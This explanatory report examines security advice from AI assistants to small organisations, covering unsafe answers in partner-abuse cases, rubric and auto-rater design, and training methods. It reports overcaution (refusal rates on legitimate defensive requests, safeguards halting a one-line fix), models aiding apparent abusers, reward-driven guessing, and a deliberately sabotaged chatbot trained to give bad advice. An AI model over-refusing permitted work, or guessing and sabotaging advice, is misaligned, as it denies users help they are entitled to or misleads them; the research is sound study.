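The law can also make a technically sound answer incomplete. A British organisation that learns of a personal data breach has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Weekends count, so a charity that discovers a breach at 5pm on Friday has until 5pm on Monday. Losing access to the donor database can count as a breach even if nobody copied it. Advice to restore the backup and carry on might therefore fix the computers but leave the charity breaking the law. Other countries have different rules and deadlines, so an assistant should mention the duty and link to the regulator, but shouldn't try to decide whether an incident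 must be reported.

### Accurate steps that could endanger someone

The best evidence on this problem comes from research on partner abuse, a more dangerous setting than a charity's office. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied questions from people whose current or former partners used phones, accounts or trackers to watch, harass or control them. They presented *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference.

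The researchers put 193 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Of these questions, 139 came from the victim's side and the rest looked as if they might come from abusers. Two researchers marked GPT-4o's answers to all 139 victims' questions and the other models' answers to 43 of them, checking each answer against about three trusted sources.

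The paper reports faults in 86% of the 268 answers, although its introduction says 81%. GPT-4o did best on accuracy and safety, but 44% of its answers were at least partly inaccurate and 54% were unsafe. Aimee's answers were unsafe in 74% of cases. The specialised chatbots were no better overall than the general ones.

"Unsafe" mostly meant that a warning was missing. The researchers noted 88 failures to warn the victim against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 failures to warn that changing something could make the abuse worse. For example, a factory reset is a reasonable way to remove most spyware from a phone, but it also wipes evidence and shows the abuser that the monitoring has stopped. If the victim then restores every app from a backup, the spyware may come back.

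Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate answers. Participants felt most confident following Aimee's answers, which the experts had most often judged unsafe. That is worrying, although participants noticed some of the danger themselves and mentioned a fear of making things worse 72 times in their comments.

The figures probably don't describe today's assistants. The models are old, and the researchers asked single questions without follow-ups. They used ready-made replies to get past the questions Ruth and Aimee sometimes began with, so we can't tell from the results whether those questions would have helped. However, the researchers told the general models to put safety first, which a frightened person might not think to do.

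### A refuge and a newsroom

A women's refuge houses the kind of people this study is about, so the missing warnings matter whenever staff ask about a resident's phone. The percentages are weak evidence for questions about the refuge's own donor database. A local newsroom differs because its likely opponent, perhaps an angry businessman or a foreign intelligence service, doesn't live with the reporter or know the family's passwords. Only the first column of situations in the table comes from the study, and the other two are inferences.

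| Advice | Someone living with an abuser | A refuge's office | A local newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the Wi-Fi | Little use, as the partner shares the network and may retaliate | Useful | Useful |
| Use an encrypted messaging app | Weak if the partner can open the phone | Useful among staff, but a resident's phone may be watched | Useful with sources, unless somebody seizes a phone |
| Remove a stranger's access to an account | Plan for retaliation and save evidence first | At once for office accounts; for a resident's account, agree a safety plan first | Usually at once, after saving the sign-in records |

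Newsrooms also have a duty to protect their sources, which the study didn't examine. A reporter who hands over a phone for inspection may expose people who never agreed to it.

An assistant can't tell any of this from the question. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) illustrates the general problem using the example of advice about getting in shape for an event. The same answer is harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner and risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

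### Which questions are worth asking

NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a summary by the same research group, suggests finding out who controls the device or account, and whether a change could provoke retaliation or destroy evidence. For a small organisation, three questions would cover most of this:

1. Is anything happening now, such as missing money, locked files or sign-ins that nobody recognises?
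2. Could anyone who might harm you get into these accounts or devices? This could be a colleague, a former partner or the IT provider.
3. Is somebody targeting your organisation or the people it helps?

Who can change the settings matters too, but the answer can cover that with "if your IT provider manages this, forward it to them".

There is a good case against asking much more. If each question made 5% of people give up (an invented figure), three questions would lose 14% of them and ten would lose 40%. Most of those who left would have been ordinary managers who only needed advice to turn on MFA. To answer detailed questions, people also have to type sensitive facts into a chatbot, and they can't answer some of them, because a person with spyware on their phone may not know it's there.

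Blanket warnings cause a similar problem. Prakash and colleagues recorded 71 complaints that answers were overwhelming, 41 of them about Ruth, which added the same preamble to every reply.

It seems best for the assistant to ask first only when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. It can answer "Should we buy a VPN?" immediately. It should ask the second question before answering "How do I remove someone from our email?", because that person may be a volunteer who left on good terms or a treasurer under suspicion. For "How do we protect ourselves?", it can open with one sentence that includes the three questions and asks the manager to reply before changing anything if one of them applies, then give the first steps.

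If the manager says that somebody may be watching a device, the assistant should suggest in its next reply that they switch to a safe one, such as a library computer. The watcher might otherwise read the conversation.

### When to decline

Assistants should refuse some security requests. All four models in the abuse study gave some help to people who seemed to be abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of those questions. A charity manager who suspects the bookkeeper of wrongdoing might ask how to read messages on the bookkeeper's personal phone. An assistant should decline and offer to help save the records the charity owns.

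A request to open a departed volunteer's work mailbox is harder to handle, because the charity may be entitled to open it but the assistant can't confirm who is asking. The assistant can refer the person to the email provider's procedure for administrators, since the provider can check whether they control the account.

Refusing too often is also harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from an owner who wants to fix the code or from an attacker, and acknowledges that restrictions have hindered people acting in good faith. An assistant faces the same problem on a smaller scale when a trustee asks how criminals guess passwords.

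*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate security requests. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems, even though hardening is purely protective.

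Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect models treat such statements as a trick because attackers make them too.

Their broad definition of refusal includes vague answers and replies such as "I'd recommend consulting a professional", which software identified by matching phrases. But a small charity would get little help from those replies either.

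Newer evidence is patchier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5% of requests, but those requests were for advanced work, such as bypassing sign-in checks, which small clubs do not need. OpenAI says that the later GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests.

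The complaint in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is about work closer to ordinary maintenance. An engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. This is one angry account from November, so it shows that such blocks still happen but not how often.

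### Could a charity get verified access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen some safeguards for people who prove who they are. These are the entry-level schemes as of early December 2026.

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Paid | Paid |
| Identity | Photo ID; organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number | Identity check; adults only |
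| Account security | MFA, which must resist phishing from 15 December | A physical security key and a second secure sign-in method |
| Decision | Target of two days | Not automatic |

A charity could apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which accepts nonprofits, but is unlikely to benefit. The program is meant for people who regularly do security work, and Anthropic says nobody needs it to patch known problems or sort through security alerts. OpenAI also lets ordinary users do general defensive work, and Daybreak Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

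The entry requirements also suit small organisations poorly. Most British charities don't yet use MFA, so those that most need help would have to do much of the work before they could apply. OpenAI's extra account security switches off recovery by email, so a volunteer who lost the keys might lose the account permanently.

Money isn't the main obstacle. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, starting in the United States, with nonprofits among the priorities. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the subsidy is credit for OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* doesn't guarantee applicants money or access. A charity with two hours a month for security can use that time better on other work than on the application.

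The charity's IT provider is a more realistic user. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for their customers after a separate application. OpenAI doesn't allow this under ordinary Daybreak approval and refers such firms to a partner programme.

If an assistant can't help with one part of a question, it should say which part and answer the rest. A manager who asks how an attacker got in and what to do now still needs to know what to do, even if the assistant can't answer the first question.

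### Whom to call

When an assistant refers someone elsewhere, it should name one contact to call first in that situation, because "contact the authorities" isn't much help to somebody whose money left the account ten minutes ago.

| Situation | First call | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Money has gone to a thief | The bank, to try to stop or recall the payment | The police fraud service, then the insurer |
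| Files are locked, or a stranger is in the email | The IT provider, or the insurer's incident line | The police; the data regulator if personal data is affected |
| A colleague is under suspicion | A trustee or owner who isn't involved | The bank if money is at risk, then a lawyer or the police |
| Somebody is targeting activists or journalists | Access Now's 24-hour helpline | The police, if the group judges that safe |
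| A partner may be watching someone | A domestic abuse service that handles technology, from a safe device | Emergency services at any point if there is immediate danger |

Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can report to the police through Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud. In Scotland victims call the police on 101, and Americans can report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

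The organisation should tell its insurer early, because policies often require prompt notice and may pay only for firms the insurer has approved. Many managers don't know whether they're insured, so the assistant should suggest that they check for cover, including any that came with a Cyber Essentials certificate, before they hire anyone.

The helpline also has to suit the problem. Prakash and colleagues found that the models often suggested abuse charities and lawyers, who can help in many ways but may not know how to deal with a tracked phone. The researchers knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in this. An assistant should therefore say what a service can do and suggest a second option in case the first can't help.

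Assistants can easily make the mistake of steering people to vendors, because companies that sell security products write much of the advice online. The models in the abuse study recommended VPNs 21 times for problems that a VPN can't solve. NYU advises preferring official documentation, government guidance and academic research to marketing. But official documentation often comes from a vendor too. Google's help page, for example, is a poor guide to whether a small organisation should buy a more expensive Google plan.

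An assistant can reduce the risk of a poor purchase by explaining what the organisation needs before naming any product, and by checking whether it already has something that meets the need. If the assistant says "You need a separate copy of the donor database" instead of naming a brand, the manager can compare options. If the organisation needs paid help, its insurer's list of approved providers is a good place to start. In Britain, the NCSC's Cyber Advisor scheme also lists consultants assessed for work with small organisations.

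Phone numbers need the most care, because criminals advertise fake support lines and pose as firms that recover stolen money. An assistant shouldn't give a bank's number from memory, since the user can find it on the back of the organisation's bank card.

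## How is an expert-audited answer set built?

Testers use an expert-audited answer set to check whether an assistant gives small organisations good advice. The set consists of realistic questions with answers or rubrics that named experts have checked, each labelled with the strength of its evidence and the date of its review. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one question. *HelpBench* has rubrics, but its questions come from individuals and its criteria carry no evidence labels or review dates.

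### Collecting the questions

Meiklejohn and colleagues started with three million Reddit posts from 2021 to 2024. They sampled 100 posts for each of nine topics, dropped any that either of two researchers rejected, and ended up with 50 questions per topic. Prakash and colleagues relied mostly on official help pages, which show what an agency expects people to ask.

Neither source has many questions from people who run charities. Charity support bodies, IT providers' helpdesks and advisers who visit small firms would be better sources. Collectors would need permission and would have to remove names, but they should leave any false assumptions in the questions. "Which VPN stops phishing?" is useful because a good answer has to correct the assumption that a VPN stops phishing.

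Most questions also need a few facts about the organisation, such as its size, its email service and who holds the administrator password. Some should deliberately omit those facts, because the best reply to "How do I remove someone from our email?" may be a clarifying question. *HelpBench* can't test for that because it includes only posts that one reply could answer.

A few hundred questions would be enough for a useful estimate. If 14% of a model's answers to 200 questions are poor, the margin of error is about five percentage points. With 450 questions, it is about three.

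### Answering before conferring

Experts should answer each question alone before they discuss it. Suppose six of ten experts would advise the eight-person charity not to pay for simulated phishing and four would advise it to pay. If they talk first, one confident speaker could turn that split into apparent agreement, and contested advice would be labelled as supported.

The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe in *Scalable Delphi*, each expert gives an estimate with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates in further rounds. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

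Meiklejohn and colleagues used a method that takes less work. One expert drafted each rubric, sometimes starting from a draft by Google's Gemini, and another expert checked it and often changed it a lot. The check probably caught many mistakes, but because the checker was reacting to a draft, the rubrics can't show how often two experts would have disagreed if each had started from scratch. A reasonable compromise is to have each expert answer alone once, then run further rounds only where the answers differ.

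For questions about priorities, the experts also need a limit on time and money. Redmiles concluded in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* that security experts are "unable or unwilling" to narrow down which behaviours matter most. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) cites a study in which 231 experts, asked for their "top 3" pieces of advice, gave 152 different ones. A panel answering "How do we protect ourselves?" should therefore have to fit its advice into 24 hours and £500, and say what it left out.

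### Recording evidence and labelling claims

Each claim should be labelled separately, because one answer can contain several kinds of advice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a division of labour worth copying. Seven medical specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence, and two more settled disputes. Every criterion containing a medical claim had to link to at least one traceable source.

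A security panel's records might look like this. The votes are invented.

| Claim | Votes for, out of ten | Main evidence | Label | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on MFA for every email account | 10 | Microsoft's data on business accounts | Supported | December 2027 |
| Buy a VPN for all staff | 5, then 0 after hearing that nobody needs files on an office computer | How VPNs work | Conditional | December 2027 |
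| Pay for simulated phishing | 4 | The hospital trial and the study of 20 companies | Contested | December 2027, or after a new trial |
| Change passwords every 90 days | 1 | NIST's 2025 standard and the 2010 study of password histories | Decayed | December 2027, or after a new NIST edition |

The organisers distinguish conditional advice from contested advice by giving the experts the missing facts and asking again, as the VPN row shows. If the experts then agree, the advice was conditional.

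HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, provides some support for this procedure. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians (Gumus, 2026, *EvidenceAgentBench*). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases where the question was clear and on 28.0% where it was ambiguous or lacked information. Where the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%.

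Physicians can apparently agree quite well that a matter is uncertain, but they find it harder to agree on an answer to a vague question. Clearer questions still won't remove most disagreement, because vagueness explained only about 3% of the variation.

HealthBench also suggests how much agreement to expect. OpenAI's researchers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and the grading model in the same range. Borgohain and Mariathas used a different measure and found that physicians split on 22.5% of all cases. They disagreed most about whether an answer should have asked for more context (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%). A security panel will probably also disagree most about when an assistant should ask a question or refer someone elsewhere.

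Nearly all these cases had just two physicians, so a disagreement couldn't show which view was more common. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full spread of votes instead of a single "correct" answer, which takes more than two people per question. Five may be enough, since in *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), a study of expert panels, no new kind of reasoning appeared after the fifth expert.

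### A rubric for the 90-day question

In *HelpBench*, each criterion is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. Positive criteria describe facts that an answer should include, and negative criteria describe errors that it should avoid. The score is

(points for facts included + points for errors avoided) ÷ maximum points

A rubric for "Should our charity change its passwords every 90 days?" might be:

| Weight | Criterion | Label of the advice |
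|---|---|---|
| +5 | States that the charity doesn't need to change passwords on a schedule | Supported |
| +3 | Says to change a password at once if there is a sign that someone else has it | Supported |
| +2 | Says what to do if a funder or insurer requires scheduled changes | Conditional |
| −5 | Recommends scheduled changes as a way to improve security | Decayed |
| −3 | States that a secure password must mix capitals, numbers and symbols | Decayed |

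The maximum is 18 points. Suppose an assistant replies that scheduled changes are unnecessary, that the charity could ask its funder to accept NIST's rule, and that every password must mix capitals, numbers and symbols. It earns the 5 and the 2 and avoids the −5 error, but it makes the −3 error and doesn't mention stolen passwords. It scores 12/18, or 67%.

A blank answer makes no errors, so it scores 8/18, or 44%.

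HealthBench's formula avoids this oddity by subtracting points for errors and dividing by the positive points alone. Under this formula, the assistant's answer scores (7 − 3)/10, or 40%, and the blank answer scores 0%.

With this formula, a harmful answer can score below zero. Gumus uses a version that turns any negative score into zero, which hides the harm. Another assistant might recommend changing passwords every 90 days and requiring mixed characters, but correctly add that staff should change a stolen password at once.

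| Answer | HelpBench formula | HealthBench formula | Version with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The assistant's partly right answer | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| Blank | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| The harmful answer | 17% | −50% | 0% |

With the floor, the harmful answer scores no lower than no answer, even though it is worse for a manager who can't check the advice. The HealthBench formula without a floor seems the best choice for security advice, because zero then means "no help" and a negative score means "worse than no help".

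Testers can convert *HelpBench* scores to this scale without re-marking any answers. They subtract the blank answer's score from each score, then divide by the difference between 100% and the blank answer's score. In this example, the result is (12/18 − 8/18) ÷ (10/18) = 40%.

The difference can be large. In the shredded-vault example, an answer that called the insecure method "thorough" scored 24 of 43 points, or 55.8%. Subtracting the 18 points a blank page would score from both numbers leaves 6 of 25, or 24%. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose their formula so that every score would fall between 0 and 1, which is convenient for averaging, but readers could easily take 55.8% to mean the answer was about half right.

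### Other repairs

Even with a better formula, an answer's good points can mask a dangerous mistake in its total score, so testers should also report how many answers contain at least one −5 error.

They should run a blank answer through the marking process too. When Gumus did this, the marking model marked the blank answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions and applied the penalty for declining to answer. Gumus then reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

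A good answer may tell the charity to follow its funder's 90-day password rule if the funder won't change it. A −5 criterion that said only "recommends scheduled changes" might penalise that answer, so the version in the password rubric above adds "as a way to improve security".

Each criterion should test one thing. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split medical criteria of the form "all of the following" or "at least one of the following" into separate items and had the same model mark the same answers again. Scores moved by up to 15.9 percentage points on average in the affected conversations, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A rubric with combined criteria may therefore still show which assistant is better but misstate how good it is.

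The weights need a written reason. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians set weights without explaining them. In the password rubric, the +5 criterion and the first −5 criterion are near-opposites, so the yes-or-no verdict controls 10 of the 18 points. That double counting is defensible, since the manager asked for a verdict, but the rubric should include that reason.

A rubric catches only the errors its writers thought of, and this flaw is the hardest to repair. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment that tested rubrics on medical answers with inserted mistakes. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the mistakes the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians agreed unanimously about them. Similarly, the rubric above would miss the error in a security answer that is right about 90-day password changes but gives the wrong minimum password length.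 In the experiment, checking against outside sources recovered some of the missed errors, but it also flagged the original answers, so it's hard to say how well it worked. For now, an expert should read a random sample of answers in full, without the rubric, and add any new kinds of error to the rubric.

### Checking the auto-rater

Meiklejohn and colleagues had 40,500 answers to mark, far too many for people, so they used an auto-rater, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human marker. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether each answer met each criterion and to explain each decision in 20 words or fewer.

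To check the auto-rater, experts marked one answer to each of the 450 questions. The correlation between their scores and the auto-rater's was 0.85, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery criteria, such as whether the key point comes first and whether the answer gives more tasks than the question warrants.

This is encouraging for checking facts, but less so for small organisations. An answer that gives them 30 correct tasks is a failure, and the auto-rater is weakest at judging this kind of failure. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the human markers weren't fully consistent about delivery either. Prakash and colleagues had a similar experience when four of their researchers marked the same 72 answers. After three rounds, the four agreed less about thoroughness than about accuracy.

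The correlations may be slightly too high, because Meiklejohn and colleagues kept adjusting the auto-rater's instructions until the match with the experts stopped improving. The match could be worse on new answers. Correlation also doesn't show whether the auto-rater marks too generously. An auto-rater that gave every answer ten points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Anyone building a new set should therefore hold back some expert-marked answers until the instructions are final, and report the average difference in score as well as the correlation.

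### Scoring contested items

The rubric for a contested question shouldn't give points for agreeing with the majority. For "Should we pay for simulated phishing?", an answer could earn points for saying that specialists disagree, describing the small benefit in the best trial, and suggesting what to do with £500. It could lose points for presenting either side as settled. An assistant can still recommend against buying.

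An answer's wording needs its own criterion. Gumus gave a point for language that matched the strength of the medical evidence, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty. Models lost this point more often than any other, and in 78% of the answers that lost it, the wording was too strong.

Testers can also ask the model for a probability. If a panel split six to four, they would ask, "What is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the panel would advise against paying?" They can then score the answer against each expert's vote using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

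| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Score if the majority view counts as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 | 0.16 |

A lower score is better, so counting every vote rewards a model that reflects the split among experts. Treating the majority answer as correct penalises that model and teaches overconfidence on the questions where experts are unsure.

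The best expected score on this question is 0.24, because the experts themselves disagree. Testers should subtract that amount when comparing contested questions with settled ones. The model that gave 90% is then 0.09 worse than the best possible score.

Ten votes are a small sample. If the panel were a random sample of experts, the share of all experts who would advise against paying for simulated phishing could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, so a model shouldn't be marked down for saying 70%. The vote share also isn't the probability that simulated phishing is worth the money, so testers can use it, but it doesn't belong in an answer to a manager.

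### Review dates and secret questions

Answer sets go out of date, and models can then lose marks for correct answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five well-known tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to those questions were out of date. On 17% to 24% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that would have been marked wrong. These figures are approximate because the automated search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

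The conclusions of even careful evidence reviews can change. Gumus built questions from new Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies. Of the 29 questions whose conclusions could be compared with an earlier version of the review, 11 had a changed conclusion.

*HelpBench* left out version-specific questions, but a set for small organisations can't do that without losing questions about where to turn on MFA. The answers to such questions can go out of date, so every criterion needs a review date. Once that date passes, testers should leave the criterion out of the score until somebody has checked it.

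Rechecking the criteria gets expensive. Suppose a set has 200 questions with six criteria each. Of these 1,200 criteria, 300 concern menus, deadlines and other details that need checking every quarter, and the rest need checking once a year. At five minutes a check and £80 an hour, the 2,100 checks would cost £14,000 a year. But many criteria rely on the same fact, such as the patching deadline. If the 300 criteria rely on 40 separate facts, and the set stores each fact only once, the cost falls to about £7,100.

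Part of the set should stay secret, because a model trained on the rubrics can repeat them without being any better at advising people. Meiklejohn and colleagues published their questions and rubrics, which lets others criticise them but also means they could end up in training data. Gumus put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every data file. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file.

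Publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half secret would allow both criticism and a fair test. A developer might train on the public half, and a much higher score there would suggest memorisation. But with 100 questions in each half and about 14% poor answers, a gap of less than ten percentage points could be due to chance. Testers have to send the secret questions to the companies whose models they test, so the secret half slowly leaks and some questions need replacing each year.

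### Choosing the experts

Many of the people who know most about a security product work for a company that sells it. Excluding them all would lose useful knowledge, but the set should record each expert's interests and count the votes with and without the experts who work for sellers. Suppose the four experts who favoured simulated phishing all work for companies that sell it. Without them, the six-to-four split becomes six to none, and readers should know that before they see the word "contested". Nobody should write or check a criterion about their own employer's product.

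Experts who have only worked for banks may be right that a control works without knowing whether a charity could maintain it. Managers of small organisations are better judges of that. The organisers could give five of these managers the model answer and watch whether they can turn on MFA in the hour it allows. If three get stuck, the answer is wrong for this audience, even if all ten experts approved it.

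A large majority of experts can also be wrong, as the long official support for scheduled password changes shows. Pooling more opinions doesn't necessarily help. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* combines experts' ratings of security advice into one list, with "Remember your passwords" and "Not identify yourself to websites" near the top.

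The best protection is a rule that votes can't override evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checked 985 clinical criteria from a newer version of HealthBench against medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of them (89%), contradicted 28, didn't mention 67, and reported a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus for the other nine. A language model did much of the checking, with an assumed error rate of up to 3%, so some of the 28 contradictions may be checking errors.

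Official guidance can also be wrong, as the FCC's old warnings about public Wi-Fi show. For each claim, the experts should therefore write down in advance what finding would change its label, so that a single dissenting expert can cite that criterion later.

### Models as stand-in experts

Lorenz and Fritz propose a much cheaper panel of language models, each with a different expert persona. The models give estimates, read an anonymous summary and revise their estimates, as people do in a Delphi study. This would suit small organisations, which can't afford a human panel, and repeating it wouldn't take months.

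The panels estimated how often various AI agents succeeded at security tasks. For two leading models, the correlation between the estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The panels also agreed with human experts on most of the quantities in three earlier studies.

But the task was easier than auditing advice. The models had the success rates of similar agents when they estimated the missing one, and their estimates became much less accurate when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests. The true rate fell within the models' stated ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases. Auditors of security advice also have no table of true values to check estimates against, for example for the benefit of phoning a supplier before changing its bank details.

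Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks, and asked six models to answer as those people. The humans often disagreed, while the models tended towards moderate answers that resembled generic best practice, even with different personas. When compared with annual surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' answers also did not reflect how practitioners' answers changed from year to year.

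Six people is a very small sample, and the models were old by the end of 2026. Still, these weaknesses are especially serious for this job, because a panel can't identify contested advice if it smooths over disagreement, or outdated advice if it doesn't notice change. Ten personas of one model could all vote the same way on simulated phishing, which would look like strong agreement but reflect only one model's opinion.

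*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* reports a more favourable result, with Gemini matching the direction of a panel of sleep experts on 95% of items. But a model can match a panel's overall view without reproducing its disagreements. The human experts also supplied context that the model lacked.

People should probably write the final criteria too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a test in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made automated marking about 27% more accurate.

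Models can still do much of the work that supports the experts. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using them to pilot a survey, which here would mean finding badly worded questions before anyone pays an expert to answer them. A model could also argue the minority's case to a panel that agreed too quickly, or compare the stored facts with NIST's and the NCSC's pages every night and alert a named person to any changes.

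## How could a model be trained to answer this way?

Developers can use an expert-audited set of answers both to train a model and to test it, if they keep the test questions out of the training data. Which training would help depends on why assistants now give bad security advice, and researchers have established only some of the causes.

### Where the bad answers come from

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models repeated errors from that text. Later training removes some common misconceptions, but a model trained on thousands of pages that recommend changing passwords every 90 days may well keep giving that advice.

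More specifically, Prakash and colleagues suspect that sellers of security products wrote too much of the training text. They noticed that some answers resembled product websites, such as the claim that the sign-in app Authy "takes security very seriously". Much security research, by contrast, is behind paywalls. They call this a hypothesis because developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it.

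The training text also stops at a fixed date. A model without web search can't know about a menu that moved afterwards, but nobody has measured how many wrong menu steps this causes. Rare facts are a problem even when they are current. Kalai and colleagues proved this for the simplified case of facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has finished only this first phase of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The MFA setting in a little-used donor database may also appear on only one page of the training text.

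Web search might make answers favour sellers, since VPN companies have good reason to push their pages up the search results. This is only a guess, and Prakash and colleagues, who tested models without search, left the question to later research.

The best-supported cause is scoring that rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, looked at ten widely used tests of AI models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a menu, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" usually earns nothing.

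In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5, by giving it one point for each correct answer to a general-knowledge question and nothing for anything else. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 32.5% to zero. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Nobody has shown that scoring answers this way explains commercial assistants' mistakes about security, though it would fit the high guessing rates of some of the newest models.

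Kalai and colleagues propose penalising mistakes in tests and telling the model the penalty beforehand. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, it should lose nine points for a wrong answer. The guess with a 30% chance of success would then average −6 points, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

### Has anyone trained a model on this kind of advice?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to give non-experts better security advice and then measured whether the training improved its answers. AI companies may do this privately.

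*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest case of this kind of training, though its purpose was to see whether people would notice a sabotaged chatbot. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2, one to give good advice and one to give bad advice, using 6,655 questions and answers about passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. Of the 15 participants, 12 followed at least some of the bad advice. The researchers didn't test whether the good copy was better than the original Llama.

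Their study shows that this kind of training can be done cheaply, on one desktop computer. At first, both copies' answers included some Windows menu steps that didn't exist, so the researchers added the correct steps to the training data. This works in a laboratory with one fixed version of Windows, but the steps would go out of date in a real office.

*Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (Islam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) also describes training a model on material for small firms, but its experiment is about looking up documents, and it doesn't report the effect of the training alone.

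Other researchers have trained security models for professionals, rather than for a trustee with two hours a month. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained for tasks such as matching a software vulnerability to the type of weakness behind it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes Cisco's chat model, which is also meant for security staff.

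The evidence for better training methods therefore comes from medicine, science and general knowledge, mostly with small models that anyone can download.

### Training against rubrics

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for each attempt. With a rubric, it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An auto-rater scores each answer against the question's rubric.
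3. The training program adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average become more likely and those below it become less likely.
4. The program repeats this for thousands of questions.

Suppose a model writes four answers to "Should our charity change its passwords every 90 days?", and each answer is scored with the HealthBench formula.

| Answer | Score | Points above or below average | The same, if no score can go below zero |
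|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 100% | +77.5 | +65 |
| Partly right | 40% | +17.5 | +5 |
| Blank | 0% | −22.5 | −35 |
| Harmful | −50% | −72.5 | −35 |

If the lowest possible score is zero, training discourages the harmful answer no more than the blank one. The *HelpBench* formula also avoids this problem. Its scores are all positive, but the differences between the four answers' scores keep the same proportions, and only those differences matter here.

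In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Qwen2.5 on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, then tested the model on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
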